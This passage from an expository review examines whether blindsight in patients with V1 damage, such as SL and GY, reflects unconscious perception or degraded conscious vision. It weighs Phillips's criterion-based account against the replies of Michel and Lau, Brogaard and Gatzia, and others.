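Mazzi and colleagues tried to remove these weaknesses by testing SL, a 45-year-old woman who had lost the right half of her visual field to a stroke. Scans showed that her left V1 was completely destroyed and did not respond to visual stimuli. Magnetic stimulation over a working visual cortex would have made her see something, but stimulation over her left V1 did not. Each stimulus appeared for 72 milliseconds in the same place while a camera monitored her eyes.

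SL did five tasks, each with two possible answers. She judged whether stripes were vertical or horizontal, whether a patch was red or green, whether a circle was light or dark grey, and whether a set of stripes or a single bar was moving up or down. In the first experiment, she then said whether she had seen the feature or guessed it. In the second, she rated her experience from 0 (none) to 3 (clear). The researchers had stressed during training that she should rate clarity, not confidence. A fifth of the trials in the second experiment contained no stimulus. The table gives her results for the stimuli that both experiments used.

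| Feature judged | Experiment 1: called "seen" | Experiment 1: correct when "guessed" | Experiment 2: some experience | Experiment 2: correct with no experience | Experiment 2: correct with a brief glimpse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 1.3% | 56.9% | 60.5% | 55.1% | 53.3% |
| Colour | 0.6% | 60.4% | 58.4% | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| Light or dark | 43.8% | 61.0% | 99.1% | too few trials | 65.5% |
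| Moving stripes | 1.6% | 53.3% | 40.4% | 52.8% | 48.4% |
| Moving bar | 10.0% | 55.3% | 66.7% | 47.4% | 50.6% |

In the first experiment, SL did significantly better than chance when she said she was guessing, in every task except the one with moving stripes. She answered "seen" on 11% of trials in that experiment, but in the second she reported some experience on 65% of trials on average. In the second experiment she did better than chance only when judging light and dark, scoring 65.5% when she reported a brief glimpse and 76.8% when she reported an almost clear experience. Mazzi and colleagues concluded that her apparent type 1 blindsight had been degraded conscious vision.

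The results do not support so strong a conclusion. If SL's successful guesses in the first experiment had depended on conscious glimpses, she should have succeeded in the second when she reported a glimpse. In four of the five tasks she did not. With colour, for example, she was at chance whether or not she reported a glimpse. She could no longer guess above chance in these tasks, and the change of scale does not explain why. She still succeeded in the fifth task, but it could not test whether she could do so without awareness, because she reported some experience on all but three of its 320 trials.

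Patients also reported on different things in the two experiments. In the first, "seen" referred to the feature, such as the colour, while in the second a "brief glimpse" could be of anything. A patient who notices a flash but not its colour should therefore answer "guessed" in the first and "brief glimpse" in the second, even if her criterion stays the same.

SL's results are much better evidence that she was aware of something. In the orientation task she reported an experience on about 60% of trials with a stimulus and on only 1.25% of trials without one. Her d' for detecting the stimulus was therefore about 2.5, even though she could not say which way the stripes ran. Mazzi and colleagues describe her as biased towards reporting a stimulus, but her criterion (c) was about +1, which means she was cautious about reporting one. Few experiments show so clearly that a person with no working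 V1 on one side can have experiences that depend on stimuli in the blind field.

Comparisons between patients also suggest that awareness and ability go together. In *The Role of Spared Calcarine Cortex and Lateral Occipital Cortex* (2004), Morland, Lê and colleagues tested seven people with hemianopia and an eighth person, JP, who had a clearly spared region in her damaged half-field. The patients had to say which way a set of stripes was drifting. GY, RA and JP scored between 87% and 100% and reported being aware of the stripes. The other five scored between 50% and 57% and reported no awareness.

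The match is perfect, but of the three patients, only GY's case bears on vision without V1. JP's stimulus fell on a part of her visual field where she could still see, and scans of RA showed activity in what was left of the V1 region. Morland and colleagues also did not test awareness formally. A patient who said he was generally aware of the stripes could still have been unaware but right on individual trials, as Weiskrantz had reported in GY.

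### Awareness of an event and awareness of a feature

SL's glimpses without colour or orientation are close to the case Brogaard and Gatzia use to defend unconscious perception. They accept that patients have feelings when something happens in the blind field, but argue that being aware of an event is different from being aware of the feature the patient is judging.

Their main evidence comes from experiments on GY by Iona Alexander and Cowey in 2010. GY could say almost perfectly whether a blurred patch was red or green if it appeared suddenly. He failed if the experimenters uncovered it slowly, or if he had his eyes shut when it appeared and then opened them. He explained that red and green set off feelings of different strength, and that without a sudden onset he had no feeling to go by. Brogaard and Gatzia compare him to a spectator at a football match who works out which fans are Swedish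 from their blue and yellow face paint. If the spectator learns that half the Danes are wearing blue and yellow too, the fans no longer appear to be Swedish. A visual appearance persists despite such information, as when the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who know they are the same length. On this view, GY was conscious of a feeling and used it as a clue to a colour he did not experience.

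This is a good reason not to treat every report of awareness as awareness of the thing judged. But Brogaard and Gatzia grant that GY had an accurate conscious perceptual experience of something happening, so he had some awareness of the stimulus. When the feeling disappeared, he could no longer name the colour. His brain must have processed wavelength to produce different feelings, but he apparently relied on the conscious feeling to choose. The argument also fits GR poorly. Brogaard and Gatzia suggest that she too would have had a feeling of something moving, but she reported clear images on seven trials and named the right shape every time.

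Such patients may sometimes be aware of colour. De Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna, in *On the bright side of blindsight* (2024), describe a patient with damage to V1 on both sides who could detect coloured objects, especially red ones. Detection was slow and took effort, but the patient reported full awareness of the colour. This fits neither type 1 nor type 2 blindsight. GY, by contrast, could name colours but said he had no sensation of them. The observations came from natural settings rather than a controlled experiment, so they cannot show how sensitive the patient was or which cues helped.

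Garric and colleagues (2019) tested other patients using a scale with a separate step for "I felt something", below "I saw something". *The nature of blindsight* reports that half of these patients could sense when a stimulus had appeared but were at chance in forced-choice tasks, a pattern Garric and colleagues called "blindsense". Blindsense is still disputed, but SL's second experiment gives it some support, at least for telling features apart.

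### Tests that do not rely on reports

One way to avoid relying on patients' criteria is to measure something they do not control. People respond faster to two targets than to one, so if a second target in the blind field speeds up a patient's response to a target in the sighted field, the patient's brain must have registered it. *Blindsight and residual vision* (Schmid, Hesse and Schenk, 2026) reviewed studies that used this redundant-target test. Positive results were usually right, with an estimated specificity of 89%. But the test detected only 42% to 77% of patients with residual vision, and positive results were stable in only 36% of cases. Several patients who showed blindsight in other tasks failed this one. Even a perfect version of the test would detect residual vision without showing whether the patient was conscious of the second target.

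Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, looked for a sign of awareness in the eyes. They recorded pupil size, blinks and microsaccades (tiny eye movements people make while looking steadily at one point) in eight patients with damage to V1 or the pathway leading to it. Four of the patients often reported seeing or sensing stimuli in the blind field. The other four reported this on fewer than 10% of trials, though none said they never saw or sensed anything there. As a group, the patients who often reported awareness showed eye responses to these stimuli, and the other four did not.

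A patient called P4 at first reported none of the targets in his blind field, although his eyes responded to stimuli there. The researchers therefore interviewed him, and he mentioned occasional sensations of movement, vibration or static, which he had thought were random. They repeated the task and told him to press a key for any sensation, whether or not he thought a stimulus had caused it. He then responded to 54% of the targets, with no false alarms.

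P4 had not known that his sensations were evidence of a target, so his problem was not quite a high criterion, which would have meant weighing faint evidence and finding it too weak. But his results also give some support to Brogaard and Gatzia. When he sensed a target, he identified its orientation correctly on 34 of 54 trials, which is better than chance, and described his answers as instinct or an "inspired guess". He was conscious of an event but apparently not of the feature he was judging.

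The eye measurements are less reliable than the group difference suggests. When Kronemer and colleagues used them to predict whether a stimulus had appeared in the blind field, the predictions were no better than chance for either group, though they worked well for the sighted field. In another patient, P5, blinks and microsaccades responded to stimuli in the blind field much as they did in the sighted field, but she reported seeing something only about 12 times. Kronemer and colleagues suggest that her eye responses may reflect unconscious processing.

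P5's results look like P4's before his interview, and eye responses alone cannot show whether she had unrecognised sensations, as he did, or unconscious vision. Researchers validate these measures against reports, so when the two disagree they have no independent way to tell which is right. They settled P4's case by asking him a better question, which still meant relying on his report. Evidence from sighted people could help if it showed that a particular eye response changed with awareness while the strength of the stimulus stayed the same. Even then, the link might not hold after damage to V1, because pupils often still respond to light in a blind field.

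## Phillips's case for degraded conscious vision and the replies to it

Ian Phillips, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, developed the old complaint about cautious answering into a full account of blindsight in an article published online in 2020 and in print in 2021. Phillips argues that patients who choose correctly between stimuli in the blind field see them consciously. In his view, their vision there is very weak, and so unlike ordinary sight that they do not report it as seeing. He limits the claim to deliberate choices, not reflexes, because those choices made blindsight famous.

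Earlier critics had compared blindsight to normal vision near its limit. Weiskrantz objected that damage to V1 removes some visual abilities and spares others, rather than weakening vision evenly. Phillips replies that brain damage should be expected to cause uneven loss, and that vision can change in character without becoming unconscious.

### The argument from simplicity

Phillips thinks his account should be the default because it uses only a conscious signal and a criterion for reporting it, which any theory of vision needs anyway. The usual account adds an unconscious signal that can guide choices but not reports. Psychologists had made a similar addition long before blindsight. In 1898 Boris Sidis found that people guessed correctly at things they said they could not see, and he credited a "secondary subwaking self". Signal detection theorists later explained such results by faint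 conscious perception and a strict criterion for reporting it. Phillips extends the argument to perception in general in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021).

Phillips's account gains less in simplicity than it seems to. In *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, Matthias Michel notes that most sceptics accept unconscious processing in the brain. For example, neurons may register the shadows of blood vessels in the eye, even though people hardly ever notice those shadows. So the only thing Phillips avoids positing is unconscious information that a person can use in a deliberate choice. Simplicity favours his account only if one conscious signal explains the results as well as the alternatives do.

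If Phillips is right that patients have experiences they do not report, changing the instructions, the permitted answers or their motivation should lead them to report some. A stronger signal should also raise both accuracy and reports of awareness, as long as the criterion stays fixed. Phillips cites GY's many responses when asked about being "aware" instead of "seeing", and the results with graded scales. He also cites an experiment in which Kentridge and colleagues told GY where a black disc would flash. At two of the locations, GY chose the right interval on 98% and 97% of trials, reported awareness on 65% and 62%, and said he was "seeing a lot". Phillips stresses that GY had not reported the same discs in other conditions. But knowing where to attend may have changed what GY experienced as well as what he was willing to report.

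Two other patients, GN and FB, had lost all the V1 that served the tested area, yet they nearly always said confidently that they saw the stimuli, and they could draw them. Using data from Dominic ffytche and Semir Zeki, Phillips roughly estimates their criteria at 0.3 and 0.4, compared with almost 1.9 for GY. GY's caution may therefore be unusual even among people without V1. Michel and Lau reply that true blindsight is rare, so a theory of it has to explain the exceptional cases. GN and FB are good evidence that vision can be conscious without V1, but they do not show that GY saw what he denied seeing.

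### What GY may experience

Phillips's description of this altered vision draws on Alexander and Cowey's experiments, in which GY could name a patch's colour only if it appeared suddenly. He told red from blue on 92% of trials when the patch appeared suddenly, but on only 48%, no better than chance, when he opened his eyes after it had appeared. Someone who sees colours can name the colour of a patch that is already there, so GY was apparently detecting the change.

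Other results point the same way. GY could not tell blue from yellow when the yellow was much brighter, which suggests that colour and brightness both affected how strongly a patch stood out. A second patient, MS, could locate a square with sharp edges but not a blurred patch. DB could tell X's from O's, but this turned out not to show that he saw shapes, because he could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, or say whether two letters in his blind field were the same.

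Phillips suggests that such patients experience a place as different from its surroundings, but not as having any particular colour, brightness or shape. He finds a parallel in people with normal sight. When two discs flash side by side in quick succession, viewers see two stationary discs and also something dark and shapeless moving between them. GY described moving stimuli in his blind field as "a black shadow moving on a black background". When shown faint stimuli, he once said his awareness score should be "minus one or minus two". Phillips argues that unawareness has no degrees, so some of what GY called unawareness must have been very dim awareness. But GY may only have meant that he was especially sure he had seen nothing.

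The parallel between blindsight and degraded conscious vision is closest for moving stimuli, but the strongest evidence for unconscious vision comes from static ones. Michel and Lau point out that Stoerig and Barth could not find a stimulus in GY's sighted field that matched a static stimulus in his blind field. As soon as the sighted-field stimulus had enough contrast to be visible, GY called it "simply 'visual'" and said it did not match at all. GY could still have had an experience too strange to match, but Phillips lacks the evidence for static stimuli that he has for moving ones.

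### Why a patient would deny it

People with normal sight also become cautious when they can barely see. In a masking experiment by Anders Sand, participants with lower sensitivity tended to have stricter criteria. Phillips plots GY against these participants and finds him extreme but not entirely outside their pattern, so a modest explanation would be enough to account for the remaining difference.

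Phillips offers several explanations for why GY might deny seeing things he consciously sees. If GY's experience contains no objects, he would naturally answer "no" when asked whether he sees anything. A vague sense that something happened might seem to come from his sighted side. Boredom may play a part, as Azzopardi and Cowey suspected. GY has also thought of himself as half blind since he was eight. Laboratories fly him around the world, he reads the papers about himself, and his contribution to science depends largely on his being unaware of what he detects. Phillips thinks this gives him a motive, not necessarily a conscious one, to avoid saying that he sees.

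Each of these explanations is plausible, but together they could account for almost any denial, whatever GY experienced. They would be more convincing if someone showed, for instance, that his reports changed with what he believed the experimenters wanted.

### Equal accuracy with unequal awareness

Weiskrantz thought the weak-vision account was wrong because a patient can be equally accurate in both halves of the visual field and still report awareness only in the sighted half. The loss of awareness therefore seems to go beyond any loss of vision.

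Persaud, Davidson and colleagues made this comparison with GY in *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight* (2011). According to Neuroskeptic, in *Blindsight and Consciousness In The Brain*, the team showed GY horizontal and vertical bars on one side, and he had to say whether the horizontal ones were on top. The bars had low contrast on his sighted side and high contrast on his blind side, so that he was right about 75% of the time on both. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the sighted side and 3% on the blind side.

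If GY was right every time he reported awareness, his accuracy on the remaining trials was only 56% in the sighted field, not far above chance, but 74% in the blind field. His reported awareness could therefore account for most of his success in the sighted field but almost none of it in the blind field. To explain the blind-field result, Phillips has to say that GY was conscious of the bars on many trials when he denied it.

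Phillips answers that people can reach the same accuracy through different experiences. For example, a colour-blind driver can recognise a stop light by its position, while someone who cannot recognise shapes can do so by its colour. If GY's experience in the blind field is much less like ordinary seeing, he may apply a stricter criterion there.

Phillips draws a parallel with Lau and Passingham's masking study, in which viewers identified a shape equally accurately at two delays between shape and mask but reported seeing it less often at the shorter one. Jannati and Di Lollo showed in 2012 that the two displays look different. At the shorter delay the shape and the mask blend into a single figure, and at the longer delay they appear as two. Viewers can work out the shape from the blend and still be reluctant to say they saw the shape itself. So equal accuracy does not guarantee similar experience.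 But those viewers clearly saw something at both delays, while it is disputed whether GY did.

The brain scans from the 2011 experiment do not settle whether blindsight is degraded conscious vision. Activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex was higher when the bars were in the sighted field, although they were fainter there. Neuroskeptic objects that signals reach the cortex mainly through V1, so one would expect less activity when V1 is damaged. Phillips adds that scientists disagree about which activity marks consciousness, and that the extra activity might come from thinking about a stimulus after seeing it.

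### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau, like Brogaard and Gatzia, accept that patients are sometimes aware of something in the blind field but doubt that this awareness explains their choices. GY could not use a feeling that something flashed to judge whether the horizontal bars were on top unless that feeling differed between the two arrangements.

Michel and Lau's argument is compatible with experiences providing such clues, as GY's feelings did for red and green. But nobody has shown that GY had similar clues to the position of the bars. Weiskrantz also found that DB sometimes did better under conditions that removed any experience he would acknowledge, which is hard to explain if the experience was guiding him.

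Michel and Lau's main argument against the caution explanation comes from GY's bets in the 2011 experiment. When betting on his answers, he bet high just as often in the blind field as in the sighted one. A general fear of losing money, or tiredness, would have affected both fields. In the blind field, however, his high bets were less closely related to his accuracy than in the sighted field. They conclude that he knew he was doing well in the blind field overall but could not tell which answers were right.

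This is a good reply to the suggestion that GY was more afraid of losing money in the blind field, but a weaker one to the suggestion that he was specifically reluctant to say "aware". GY was betting on whether his answers were right, and he could have learned over decades of testing that his guesses usually are. Phillips also notes that the bets had the same flaw as in the 2007 experiment, because GY could do no better than to bet every time. According to a later analysis by Maniscalco and Lau, GY's bets in the blind field still seemed to reflect his accuracy better than chance. Overgaard took this as support for conscious vision.

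Michel and Lau also argue that a reluctance to call blind-field experience "seeing" does not explain why reports change within that field. Changing the contrast, speed or location of a stimulus can alter how often a patient reports awareness without a matching change in accuracy. People with normal sight are not good at keeping separate criteria for different places, or at changing them quickly. They add that if GY had strange experiences, he should have learned to use them, as people learn to use devices that turn images into sounds or touch. After years of testing, he still could not judge his blind-field answers as well as his sighted-field answers.

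It is unclear, however, whether GY ever had suitable training, since taking part in many experiments is different from getting feedback on which faint impressions were reliable. Michel and Lau are also cautious about their central comparison, because Persaud and colleagues matched only how well GY could tell the bars apart. The bars may have been harder to detect in the blind field, which could have lowered his reports of awareness.

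### A criterion inside perception

Michel and Lau propose that, besides the criterion for saying yes, there is a perceptual criterion that a sensory signal must reach to produce any experience. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but people do not constantly have faint experiences of elephants. If GY's perceptual criterion is too high for the weakened signals that remain after his injury, he would not experience most stimuli in his blind field, but the same signals could still guide his choices.

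This proposal needs only one visual signal, which is unconscious below the perceptual criterion and conscious above it. Phillips's argument from simplicity was largely about avoiding a second signal, so it has less force against this proposal.

Phillips had anticipated the idea. He objects that it still adds a second criterion, which traditional signal detection theory does not include. He also thinks that telling a patient to report being "aware" instead of "seeing" is more likely to change what the patient says than what the patient experiences. But he grants that he would not object to the extra criterion if there were strong independent reasons to believe in it.

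Michel and Lau offer such reasons. Some illusions change the measured criterion even though they seem to change what people perceive. Jin and Glickfeld (2019) shifted mice's criteria, with little effect on sensitivity, by altering the activity of neurons in V1. The alterations came unpredictably from one stimulus to the next, too fast for the mice to have changed strategy. Another group shifted monkeys' criteria by altering activity in the superior colliculus.

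These experiments show that a measured criterion can change without a change in willingness to answer. They weaken Phillips's claim that his theory is simpler, but they do not show that GY's perceptual criterion is abnormal. Signal detection measures alone cannot distinguish a patient who has a weak experience and withholds it from one who has no experience to report.

The two sides also explain GY's unstable criterion for static stimuli differently. Phillips thinks people use past experience to keep their criteria stable. For example, they judge whether a line is upright more consistently than whether it leans at 13 degrees, because they have a lifetime of noticing whether things are upright. GY relies on his sighted field in daily life, so he has little experience of static things in his blind field, though he may have more experience of moving ones.

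On Michel and Lau's account, people normally keep their answers consistent by noticing whether they see anything. GY can do this with moving stimuli, which he is sometimes aware of. With static stimuli he has no experience to go by, so when experimenters press him to be less strict, he keeps trying different criteria.

Michel and Lau object that nobody has shown patients use motion in the blind field more than static vision in everyday life. Their own explanation assumes that GY was unaware of the static stimuli, but criterion jitter was supposed to help decide whether he was. Criterion jitter fits both accounts, so it cannot count as evidence for either without a further test.

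### Awareness of something and awareness of the right thing

Michel later used Phillips's point about different experiences against the sceptics. An experience has many features, and people may base their choice on one and their report on another. Michel uses the term "criterion content fallacy" for the inference that people who are aware of something must be aware of the feature they are judging.

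His main example is an experiment by Megan Peters and Lau (2015) on people with normal sight. The viewers judged the tilt of a masked patch of stripes in each of two intervals, but one interval contained no stripes. They then bet on the judgement they trusted more. As soon as they could judge the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the interval with the stripes more often than chance. Sceptics took this as evidence against unconscious perception. Michel replies that a viewer who saw only a greyish blob would also know which interval to bet on, so the tilt itself could have remained unconscious.

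This removes one argument against unconscious perception but doesn't provide an argument for it. It is a good description of SL, who often reported a glimpse but could not tell which way the stripes ran. It is harder to apply to GY's results with the bars, because he reported no awareness of any kind on 97% of the blind-field trials.

Nartker and colleagues (2025) found evidence more favourable to Phillips. They studied inattentional blindness, in which people busy with a task fail to report something unexpected in plain view. Participants tended to under-report what they had noticed, and those who said they had noticed nothing could still answer questions about the object better than chance. If people with undamaged brains under-report in this way, GY's caution needs less special explanation. But an unexpected object that appears once is very different from a stimulus that GY knew was coming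 and had looked for on hundreds of trials.

Michel and Lau want researchers to compare conscious and unconscious perception at equal signal strength, meaning how well a person can tell the stimuli apart, because otherwise an apparent effect of consciousness may just be the effect of a stronger signal. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), objects that signal strength might be part of consciousness. By analogy, a study of how height helps basketball players should not compare only players with equally long bones, even though bone length and height can vary separately (people are a centimetre or two taller in the morning). On global workspace theory, information is conscious when it is widely available for tasks such as reporting, remembering and planning. If telling stimuli apart is one of these tasks, matching people's ability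 to do it removes part of what the researcher wants to study.

In the comments, Michel answered that the separation in blindsight is far larger than a centimetre of height, and Lau pointed to patients who deny seeing but are right 80% to 90% of the time. Schwitzgebel suggested that such patients might be exceptions who perform the task in an unusual way. His doubt affects what researchers may infer from blindsight about the purpose of consciousness more than the dispute about GY. Although matching could hide a difference in awareness, GY's reports still differed greatly after matching, which needs an explanation.

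### What each side would accept as refutation

Michel and Lau say that if sceptics count every difference in reporting as a difference in willingness to answer, no result could persuade them that awareness can differ when sensitivity is equal. Michel proposes measuring how closely people's bets or visibility judgements follow their accuracy when they see normally, and using this to predict how closely they should follow it when the stimuli are hard to see. If they followed it much less closely than predicted in a task free of response bias, that would be evidence of unconscious perception.

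Phillips has already said that he would not accept such a result by itself. Even if patients clearly failed to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, the cause might be extra noise or forgetting after the choice, and the failure would count against him only given a theory that links this kind of self-knowledge to consciousness. But his account is still testable, because he says there is no known class of stimuli that patients can tell apart but never report experiencing. If researchers found one, and patients kept denying any experience under every reasonable change of question, incentive and training, his main prediction would have failed.

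Michel and Lau say Phillips would have to show that the unusual experiences he attributes to GY make some difference to what GY can do, not just claim that GY has them. One test would be to train GY, with feedback, to notice faint impressions. Phillips's account would gain support if GY could then use these impressions to tell which of his answers about static stimuli were right. His accuracy would have to stay the same, because otherwise the training might have strengthened his vision and created experiences that he did not have before.
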